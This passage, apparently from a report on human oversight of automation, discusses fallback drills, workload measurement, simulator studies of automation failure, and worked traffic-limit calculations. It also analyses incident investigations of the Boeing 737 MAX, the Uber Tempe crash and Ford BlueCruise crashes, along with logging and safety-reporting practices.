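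UK financial regulation already contains a version of this idea. Shelby explains that firms must decide how much disruption to each important service would be tolerable and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. He argues that firms should apply this to AI, because a system can be accurate, fair and well documented even if the firm has no rehearsed way to carry on without it.

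The main objection is the cost of paying staff to wait for rare emergencies. NATS argued this when it estimated that near-complete manual backup would take about 200 more people. A version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, a ratio that Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called arbitrary. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70 if all 3,000 of its cars were operating.

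The criticism of the staffing ratio is fair. A team's workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long they take, so a car that asks for help once a month needs far less support than one that asks every hour. A requirement to answer requests within a set time during a simulated citywide outage would test whether the team can handle its workload, and would let a company choose between hiring staff and building cars that ask less often. A company with a seemingly generous ratio could still fail the test if its cars all asked for help at once.

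Drills also carry safety risks. Doctors who switch off a helpful detection tool for three days may miss growths it would have found, and a plant run by hand may have more upsets. Advocates answer that organisations can do much of the practice in simulators, tabletop exercises or controlled trials on one unit. They would also give existing operators and supervisors the authority to switch off the AI instead of creating new posts. They accept that the value of an additional drill probably varies by sector, and have not yet offered a cost-benefit analysis.

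The best argument for testing whether staff can work without the AI is that an organisation that never does so doesn't know whether it has a fallback. Simulators have limits because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. But even a simple exercise can show that half the night shift has never worked without the AI. If training or hiring enough people costs too much, the organisation can reduce the number of cars, patients or aircraft that would need them at the same time.

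## Finding the limits of oversight through workload studies and task analysis

To set a limit on traffic, an organisation has to know how many aircraft or vehicles one person can handle after the automation has failed. Gaube and colleagues name two ways to look for this number before an accident happens, workload studies and cognitive task analysis, but do not describe how to carry out either. In a workload study, researchers put people in a simulator and record how they cope as the job gets harder. In a cognitive task analysis, they break the job down into what an expert has to notice, decide and do, and work out how long each step takes.

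### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. Twelve aircraft may be easy for a rested controller to manage on a clear morning but too many for a tired one in a storm, so the number of aircraft alone does not measure workload.

The best-known workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s. According to NASA, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the score is a weighted average of the six ratings. People usually fill it in after the task, so the score can hide short peaks in workload. A controller who was overwhelmed for two minutes out of 30, long enough for a collision, may report a moderate load.

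Instantaneous self-assessment catches such peaks because controllers rate their workload from one to five while they work, usually every two minutes, but giving the ratings interrupts them. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) found that people did worse at a tracking task while they had to give ratings, whether they spoke or pressed a key. The reference page *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* cites a comparison in which air traffic controllers did worse only when they used a keyboard. Spoken ratings therefore look safer, although controllers also need their voices for the radio.

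Researchers can also add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less spare attention. But the second task adds to the load, and a very busy controller may ignore the light. The researchers then know that the controller has no spare attention left, but not how overloaded the controller is.

Researchers can use eye, heart and brain signals to estimate workload without asking the controller questions. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, tracked the eyes of 24 novices as they controlled simulated traffic. With twelve aircraft instead of six, the novices blinked less and their pupils widened. Together, blink rate and pupil size accounted for up to 94% of the variation in workload. However, pupils widened by an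 average of only 0.03 millimetres, about a tenth of the typical spread between people, and the room had no windows and constant lighting. In a control room, researchers would need a baseline for each controller and a way to allow for changes in light.

Heart signals can reflect stress or physical effort as well as workload, and movement can spoil a brain recording. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* gives the hypothetical example of a pilot whose head movements contaminate the signal just before a critical part of the approach. Even when a clean signal shows that an air traffic controller's workload is high, it does not identify which aircraft the controller has overlooked.

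### Simulating a failure

A study of automation failure typically goes through these stages:

1. Participants learn the task and practise it by hand.
2. They work with the automation in normal traffic until they are used to it.
3. The automation stops or makes an error without warning.
4. Researchers record how long participants take to notice and whether any aircraft lose separation, commonly by coming within five nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between them vertically.
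5. They time how long it takes to bring the traffic back under control, and compare the results with those of people who had less automation or none.

Most of the evidence comes from scripted automation, so applying it to AI requires some caution. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), co-written by researchers at NATS, reports that no operational system yet automates controllers' decisions.

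In the largest of three recent studies, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students in a simulated sector that typically held eight aircraft. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the students had to judge whether those aircraft would come too close. Over three 30-minute sessions, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six.

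The two groups caught similar shares of the missed conflicts, but students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the required separation. Griffiths and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people performed worse after a failure if the automation had been doing more of the work.

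The students rated their workload on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point above a student's own average, the odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. At one point above average, a student who normally caught 75% would catch about 63%. Students with a high average workload did no worse than the others, so a warning system should compare each controller's workload with that controller's usual level. But the team's previous experiment found no effect of workload, so it is too early to base a threshold on this result.

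Griffiths and colleagues timed the whole response, so their figures do not show whether students were slow to notice the conflict or slow to solve it. Navia and colleagues could separate the two because they tracked where people looked. Their novices had no automation, which makes their task similar to a controller's after a tool has failed. In an easy conflict, two aircraft would lose separation after 140 seconds unless someone intervened. People who failed to prevent this spent less time looking at the two aircraft and mostly did nothing. In a harder conflict, three aircraft would lose separation after 240 seconds. People who failed looked at the aircraft for longer than those who succeeded but did not give enough instructions. Success usually took at least two instructions. An alert might have helped with the first conflict, but in the second people needed help finding a solution.

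Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested 20 professional air traffic controllers in France. The controllers handled more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three conflicts at once. They worked with a full set of automated tools for eight minutes, then without the extra tools for another eight. The tools then came back with faults, such as a conflict solver that marked aircraft as dealt with when it had not solved the conflict.

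Every minute, the controllers rated how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic. An expert also rated them in each phase. Neither set of ratings changed significantly, even when the tools were faulty. The faults may still have done harm. Technical problems left only 17 controllers in the analysis, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden some of the harm. The published results also don't include losses of separation, so it is unclear whether the controllers coped with the faults or failed to notice them.

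When looking for the limits of oversight, it is better to record both workload ratings and performance, because either measure can mislead. Controllers make more effort as the task gets harder, so their performance may hold steady until they have no more effort to give. If a controller's workload ratings rise while aircraft stay safely separated, the controller is probably using up reserves. If the ratings stay flat while aircraft get too close, the controller has probably missed something. A traffic limit should be based on whichever problem appears first.

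### Mapping what an expert does

Cognitive task analysis usually starts with interviews about hard cases. An analyst might ask an air traffic controller to recall an evening when storms closed half of a sector, and draw up a timeline. They then go through the timeline again, with the analyst asking what the controller noticed at each point, what else it could have meant, which options were available, and how late each would still have worked. To plan a fallback, the analyst also asks what the controller would have done without a particular tool.

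Task analysis maps cues, decisions and deadlines. The analyst looks for steps that no one could complete because they lack a cue, a workable action or enough time. EUROCONTROL's *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (2000) provides a baseline list of controllers' tasks and thought processes, but an analyst would have to update it for AI tools.

Experts often cannot describe what they do from memory. Navia and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 13 air traffic controllers watched recordings of their own eye movements during a simulated conflict and explained their thinking. Planning a solution was the most complex phase, and the controllers differed considerably in how they used the information. Other research they cite found that people tend to check altitude first, then direction, then speed. This order saves time because two aircraft that stay at well-separated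 altitudes cannot conflict, whatever their direction.

Interviews are biased because controllers tend to choose cases they managed to resolve. They may also misremember how long a step took, so the analyst should time the important steps in a simulator.

### A controller without conflict detection

Suppose a controller has 12 aircraft in a sector when the tool that detects conflicts fails. The aircraft form 66 pairs, and altitude rules out all but 15, which need a closer look. One of these 15 pairs will lose separation in 140 seconds, as in the easy conflict above. The step times below are invented. The last column assumes that radio calls and handovers take half of the controller's time, which doubles the time needed for sorting, judging and choosing.

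| Step | Cue or decision | Seconds without other work | Seconds with routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the tool has failed | An alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Sort the pairs by altitude | Altitude labels, climbs and descents | 20 | 40 |
| Judge 15 pairs at 4 seconds each | Where and when the paths cross | 60 | 120 |
| Choose an instruction | A free altitude with no other traffic | 10 | 20 |
| Give the instruction and wait for the aircraft to move clear | The pilot's reply and the radar | 35 | 35 |
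| Total | | 135 | 225 |

Without other work, the controller barely has enough time. With routine work, the controller is 85 seconds too late if the dangerous pair is the last one checked, and 25 seconds too late if it is found halfway through. If the conflict were 240 seconds away, the controller would have 15 seconds to spare, which is too short even to choose a second instruction.

If the tool fails without an alarm, the controller may have no cue, because an empty list of alerts looks the same whether the sector is safe or the tool has stopped. More training would not supply that cue, so the designers would need to add an independent signal that shows whether the tool is working.

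An imperfect tool may at least keep controllers in practice. An interviewee in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, describes a tool for which at least half of the flagged conflicts were false alarms. Controllers had to get good at spotting these, which is much the same skill they would need if the tool failed. A more accurate tool would give them less practice.

### From seconds to a traffic limit

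We can repeat the calculation for fewer aircraft, assuming that sorting time and routine work shrink in proportion to traffic and that the same share of pairs needs judging.

| Aircraft in the sector | Pairs to judge | Seconds needed | Seconds to spare before the 140-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 225 | −85 |
| 10 | 10 | 159 | −19 |
| 9 | 8 | 136 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 116 | 24 |

Going from nine aircraft to twelve increases traffic by a third but the time needed by about two thirds, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. Nine aircraft is just feasible for this conflict, with four seconds to spare. One garbled radio call could use up those four seconds, so eight would be a more reasonable limit.

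Official methods also convert seconds of work into aircraft, but they describe normal operations. In the simple method that FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* sets out, each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time:

aircraft in the sector = average flight time in the sector ÷ 36 seconds, up to a maximum of 18

If aircraft take 12 minutes to cross the sector, the sum gives 20, so the maximum of 18 applies. The same presentation gives a Brazilian formula based on radio calls:

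aircraft per controller = share of time available × flight time ÷ (calls per aircraft × length of a call)

If 60% of the controller's time is available and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross and needs six calls of nine seconds each, the result is eight aircraft. The two methods' results differ by more than a factor of two for the same crossing time. An organisation should check either number against its own sectors before using it.

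In 2018, the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced the table of flight times with a workload model. The model adds up the time controllers spend on tasks such as handovers, altitude changes and keeping aircraft apart. The threshold is 90% of the time available, or 810 seconds in 15 minutes. If each aircraft took 36 seconds of work with an AI tool and 54 seconds without it, a controller could handle 22 aircraft in 15 minutes with the tool but only 15 without it.

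Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, staff can lower a sector's traffic threshold during storms or equipment outages. Exceeding the threshold triggers an alert and a review, not an automatic ban on more traffic. The alerts normally forecast traffic one and a half to two and a half hours ahead, which helps with a planned outage but not with a sudden failure, when the aircraft are already in the sector.

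### Why averages mislead

Suppose 30 aircraft enter a sector each hour and each stays for 12 minutes. On average, six are there at once, below the limit of eight. But if ten of them arrive within ten minutes, all ten will be in the sector together, exceeding the limit even though the hourly total is still 30.

A limit on entries per hour therefore needs a second limit on how many aircraft are present at once. Even 15 minutes can be too long to average over. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, argued for rethinking the FAA's 15-minute alerts, since its system already predicted the traffic in each sector minute by minute. Another approach is to lower the hourly limit in advance. In an example from *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity*, a sector that can handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic has its limit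 cut to 38 if they arrive in waves, or to 30 if many are climbing or descending.

A limit on the number of vehicles per remote operator has the same weakness if it is based on average demand, because a power cut can cause many cars to request help at once, as happened in San Francisco.

Computer simulations can test thousands of arrival patterns cheaply, but they leave out controllers' judgement. The FAA presentation notes that these simulations are often said to measure task load, not workload. A sensible study would time real controllers on a few difficult patterns, then use those times in a simulation to test many more.

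### How far to trust the simulator

Study volunteers expect something to go wrong. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, the students had to catch the automation's mistakes and met six in 90 minutes, whereas a working controller might go for months without one. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a test of 18 pilots who responded more slowly, and followed procedures less well, when an emergency was unexpected. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that participants also become practised, through repetition, at handling the few kinds of failure they see.

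This bias mostly makes people look better than they would be at work. If qualified controllers who are waiting for a failure still cannot respond in time, controllers who do not expect one are unlikely to do better. Simulator studies can therefore provide stronger evidence that oversight is infeasible than that it is feasible. This argument does not hold when the participants are students, because experts might succeed where students fail. To test feasibility, researchers could disguise the purpose of the session and count only each person's response to the first failure, though they would need many more participants.

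Low workload can also be dangerous. *A multimodal and signals fusion approach* notes that performance drops sharply when workload or stress is either very low or very high. Griffiths and colleagues found no sign of a drop at low workload. Their students missed more conflicts when workload rose, even with the more capable automation. But their 30-minute sessions with regular tasks were a poor test of boredom. A study of underload should include hours of quiet traffic before anything fails.

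If people do miss more in quiet periods, supervisors can merge sectors, rotate staff more often or return some automated tasks to controllers. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes an air traffic control simulator designed to reduce automation when a controller's measured vigilance drops. This could work if the measurement is reliable, but it gives more work to someone whose attention has just dropped. The first tasks returned should therefore be ones that can wait.

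Rare failures are the hardest to study. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing conflict-detection aids, reports that safety-critical events are so scarce in public data that developers need experts to help write test scenarios. Small samples add uncertainty. If 20 controllers each face one simulated failure and all cope, the true share who would fail could still be as high as about 14%.

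Researchers can partly get around this by causing a failure on purpose to learn how people respond, and using operating records to estimate how often it happens. But how people respond depends partly on how often failures happen, because people monitor a very reliable system less closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Controllers who see a tool miss one conflict in five will probably watch it more closely than controllers whose tool misses one in 10,000, and no laboratory study can run long enough to reproduce the second case.

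Cognitive task analysis works for rare failures as well as common ones. An analyst can find a missing cue or an impossible deadline before the failure has ever happened, but only if someone has thought of that failure. Real incidents reveal the failures that nobody imagined.

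## Finding the limits of oversight through incident investigation

An accident shows that oversight failed, but not that it was infeasible. To establish that, investigators need evidence that other competent, properly equipped people would also have failed, and a list of the overseer's mistakes is not enough.

### Judging feasibility after the event

Investigators first combine machine logs, voice recordings and video into one synchronized timeline, starting when the error occurred rather than when an alarm sounded. For each moment, they work out what the overseer could see and hear, and which actions would still have prevented the harm. They have to leave out anything people learned only later, such as which of five alarms mattered.

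Investigators then ask how other trained people would have coped. They can look for events in which someone else met the same problem, or replay the sequence in a simulator with people who don't know what is coming. Ideally they would test two groups, one with only the training and equipment the overseer had, and one with what a well-run organisation would have provided.

| With the overseer's actual preparation | With proper preparation | Likely conclusion |
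|---|---|---|
| Most cope | Most cope | Oversight was feasible, and something went wrong for this overseer |
| Most fail | Most cope | Oversight was feasible, but the organisation left the overseer unprepared |
| Some cope | Some cope | Oversight was feasible but unreliable |
| Nearly all fail | Nearly all fail | Oversight was infeasible |

### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the false reading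 persisted. To prevent this, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the motor that moved the tail.

MCAS was conventional software, but its safety depended on people correcting its errors. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, examines that dependence. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input, act immediately and follow memorised procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing expected pilots to deal with a malfunction within three seconds, although they did not know MCAS existed. On these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

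Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers moved the tail directly and did not simulate a failed sensor. The test pilots saw a wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls get heavier. The real failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the tests also did not include repeated activations of the software. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

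Three crews faced this fault, and one landed safely. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor that moves the tail, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. They also had an extra pilot in the cockpit. The next crew kept countering the software with the control-wheel switches but did not fully correct its last few inputs. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches while the tail was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

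The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including better methods for testing such assumptions before certification. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesia's investigators also found that the assumptions "turned out to be incorrect".

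### The case against the crews

Others give more weight to the crews' performance and training. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), these included lapses in training, poor cooperation in the cockpit and inadequate maintenance, as well as the design.

The dispute over the Ethiopian crash was sharper. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the MCAS inputs, and the NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB as saying that the crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under existing procedures. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* says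 that France's BEA believed inadequate crew actions played a role, particularly before MCAS first activated. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* says that the crew did not reduce thrust and that the resulting speed made manual control extremely difficult.

The parties also dispute how well prepared the Ethiopian crew were. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. But Aviation Week reported that regulators had required airlines only to pass on written instructions, not to provide formal training. None of the parties was wholly disinterested, since Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned and the NTSB represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft.

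The NTSB's two positions are compatible. Its 2019 report concerned what a manufacturer may assume about pilots in general, and its chairman said the report did not analyse these pilots' actions. A correct response could have saved the Ethiopian aircraft even if many trained crews would not have responded correctly.

One success in three flights shows that recovery was possible, but three flights are too few to show how reliable it was. They are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The Lion Air crews also hadn't been told about MCAS, as a properly equipped crew would have been. For the Ethiopian crew, recovery probably became less feasible during the flight. Early on, they could have reduced thrust and corrected the tail before using the cutout switches, but at high speed recovery may have been beyond most crews. Trials with many unsuspecting crews and the full set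 of alerts, ideally before certification, would have been the best way to measure how reliably crews could recover.

### The driver who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The one operator, who sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, had time to act but was not watching the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's logs and a camera facing the operator.

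| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the object will stay in the next lane | Looking down as the road straightens |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
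| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

An attentive driver might not have spotted the pedestrian until the vehicle left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites in a later report, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after a brief glance away, which would leave only half a second to spare at the lower end of the NTSB's range.

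The estimate is cautious, however, because it subtracts the full braking time from the time to impact. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the operator had about a second more than the NTSB allowed. This strengthens the agency's conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

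Whether oversight was feasible depends on when we start counting the time the operator had to respond. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so oversight would have been infeasible if the operator's job had been to wait for alerts. But Uber had told operators to watch the road continuously and keep their hands and feet near the controls. This operator was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

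### Two hands-free crashes investigated in 2026

The NTSB used much the same reasoning in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report covers Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver watches the road. In early 2024, two cars using it hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph, because false detections could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit.

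In San Antonio, Texas, the driver of a Ford had a clear view of a stopped car for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it, and she is a good comparison because she met the same obstacle on the same road. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the road for a total of only one second, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The NTSB concluded that he had had adequate opportunity to act.

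The NTSB reached the same conclusion about a crash in Philadelphia, but the evidence was weaker. The driver was drunk, probably using her phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed, the road's geometry allowed her to see the stopped cars for about five seconds before reaching them, compared with almost eight at the speed limit, but a car ahead may have hidden them until it swerved. That car's driver avoided them but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford's BlueCruise module had saved data from only the last two seconds before the crash, so the NTSB could not determine when the stopped cars came into view.

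Investigators also tested the camera meant to keep drivers attentive. When a person in the same model of car looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded that person as looking through the windscreen. In San Antonio, even the driver's briefest glances at the road had reset the warning timer. When an overseer's attention lapses, the equipment meant to prevent the lapse may therefore have failed too.

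Other recent cases, including the first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland and the San Francisco blackout that affected Waymo, do not yet appear to have published findings. News-based databases are a poor substitute for these findings. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* collects reports of the Garmin landing. Some reports say that the pilot was incapacitated and others that the crew chose to let the system land. The landing is variously classified in the AI-generated labels as an incident, a hazard and "complementary information".

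### Whether predictable inattention counts

One view is that oversight is infeasible if ordinary people cannot keep it up. In its Tempe report, the NTSB wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Its BlueCruise report cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. If almost anyone would stop watching after enough uneventful hours, almost nobody can meet the standard of an "attentive driver" for a whole shift.

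The opposing view is that inattention is a failure of oversight that people and organisations can prevent. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional mind-wandering from intentional misuse such as watching videos, which includes streaming a show on a test drive. After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in each vehicle and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds. If such measures work, calling the oversight infeasible would excuse a company that had not tried them.

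Both views can be right, because they concern different tasks. Braking for this pedestrian was feasible, but watching the road alone for hours, with almost no supervision, may not have been. Investigators could test this by checking how other operators behaved in the same job. The problem is probably the person if only one operator in 50 regularly looked away for long periods, and the job if most did. Uber already had video of its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed it.

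### Hindsight, blame and near misses

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone reading about the 737 MAX crashes today knows that the stabilizer on the tail mattered more than the airspeed alerts, but the pilots had to work that out while the controls were shaking. Simulator trials reduce this hindsight bias only if the participants don't know which accident they are replaying.

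Recordings can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a crash look less avoidable than it was. In the Tempe video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video.

The person nearest the accident is the easiest to blame, because their mistake comes last and is often on camera. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, attributed several contributing factors to Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had removed the second operator about five months before the crash and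 had disabled the vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, the vehicle's manufacturer, ran simulations and found that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

Near misses are valuable because they show how people succeed, and investigators who see only failures will underestimate how often people cope. But near misses often leave few records. After the flight that survived the MCAS fault, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, and the aircraft then took off again with the fault. AVweb lists poor documentation of earlier problems among the maintenance failures. In San Antonio, investigators learned of the driver who changed lanes in time only because someone else crashed.

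Crash counts are also incomplete. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation with the US road safety regulator, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later. The NTSB concluded that the regulator's database probably misses many crashes, so these totals are not a fair way to compare the two systems' safety.

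### What an AI system has to record

The Tempe investigation could determine whether oversight was feasible because Uber's vehicle had logged each change in how it classified the pedestrian and had filmed its operator. The Ford data were much less complete. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and the continuous record of BlueCruise's operation that the car sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the crash. Other transmitted data did show that, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, the car had warned the driver about looking away from the road. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash.

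The NTSB wants cars with partial automation to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, any refused activation, alerts to the driver, and faults. To judge whether a person could have overseen an AI system, investigators need more:

| Question | What the system should log |
|---|---|
| What did the AI do? | Inputs, outputs, software version and faults |
| What could the overseer know? | What the display showed, and the time of every alert |
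| What was the overseer doing? | Commands, conversations and, where justified, gaze |
| What could the overseer still change? | Available controls, refused commands and how long each action took to work |
| How do others cope? | The same data from near misses and ordinary operation |

All of these records need a common clock, because an error of one second would have changed the answer in the Tempe investigation. The system also has to store its outputs, since an AI model may produce different ones when investigators run it again. If the AI is an agent that can delete or alter files, a separate recorder should keep the logs.

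An incident recording must begin before the error. The EU requires new cars to save data on their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has extended its recording period for basic vehicle data from 5 to 20 seconds, but does not require data on automation. Thirty seconds may be enough to investigate a braking failure, but it would be far too short for an air traffic tool that plans up to 30 minutes ahead, because the controller might have accepted the faulty route long before two aircraft came close.

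Continuous recording is intrusive, and staff may reasonably fear that managers will use it to discipline them. An organisation could keep full recordings only for accidents, near misses and a random sample of ordinary shifts. Without the random sample, investigators cannot tell whether it was unusual for an overseer to look away.

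## How findings reach operators, developers and regulators

A finding that nobody could have overseen a system is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, the air service's safety staff pass such findings to controllers and ground staff, developers and vendors, and regulators.

The safety staff get much of their information from supervisors, who report incidents to the service's design, management, safety and legal teams. Those teams report to regulators "if necessary". If they misjudge a finding or withhold it, it may never reach anyone outside the organization.

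### What each route can change

Suppose a simulator study shows that controllers cannot check an AI tool's routes once a sector holds more than 15 aircraft. A supervisor could cap the sector at 15 aircraft the same day. The vendor could redesign the display so that controllers can check routes faster. A regulator could require every vendor to determine this limit for its tool before selling it.

| Who acts | What they can change | How fast | Evidence they need |
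|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Traffic limits, procedures, whether the tool is on | Minutes to days | A credible suspicion |
| Developers and vendors | Algorithm, interface, alarms | Weeks to months | Logs, and ideally a failure they can reproduce |
| Regulators | Certification, licence terms, reporting duties | Days in an emergency, otherwise often years | Signs that the problem goes beyond one operator, and some idea of what a rule would cost |

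Operators need the least evidence because they can easily lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. After the US ground stop of November 2026, the FAA paused the installation of new routers until it knew the cause, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). But restrictions cost money every day, so managers are under pressure to lift them before anyone has fixed the problem.

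A redesign can remove the cause but also introduce a new fault. Regulators are slower, but only they can make other operators and vendors act, and they can move fast in an emergency. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, then took 20 months to approve the changes that let it fly again.

### How aviation collects reports

Airlines and air traffic services must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk, acting on it and checking that the action worked. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) approves the system run by NATS, an air traffic service. NATS must also notify the CAA of significant changes to its systems, and the CAA chooses which changes to audit.

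In 2021 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) audited 22 of the 88 changes that NATS notified, according to the CAA's independent review of the 2023 flight plan failure. That year the supplier rewrote the flight plan software and left out a check that would have kept it running in 2023. The CAA did not audit the rewrite because it thought a significant safety risk unlikely. It was right about safety, but it did not choose what to audit by how much traffic a failure would stop. Even an audit might have missed the problem.

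Under an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, staff must also report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisation has another 72 hours to pass each report on. NATS sent the CAA two such reports about the 2023 failure. The one from air traffic operations went out at 19:15 the next day and recorded no safety concerns from operational staff. The engineers' report followed the morning after.

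Besides accidents, the list of occurrences includes a significant overload of a controller's sector that could make the service worse, so a supervisor should report that a controller was overloaded for ten minutes even if every aircraft stayed safely apart. This is probably the closest any of these schemes comes to requiring reports of infeasible oversight.

People may keep quiet if they could lose their licence over a report. NASA has therefore run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. It removes names before sharing reports and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The UK has a similar independent programme, CHIRP.

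European law also protects people who report honest mistakes to their employers, but not those who break rules wilfully or show serious disregard for an obvious risk. Aviation calls this principle "just culture". NATS followed it in 2023, when investigators told interviewees that the investigation was about the incident, not individuals.

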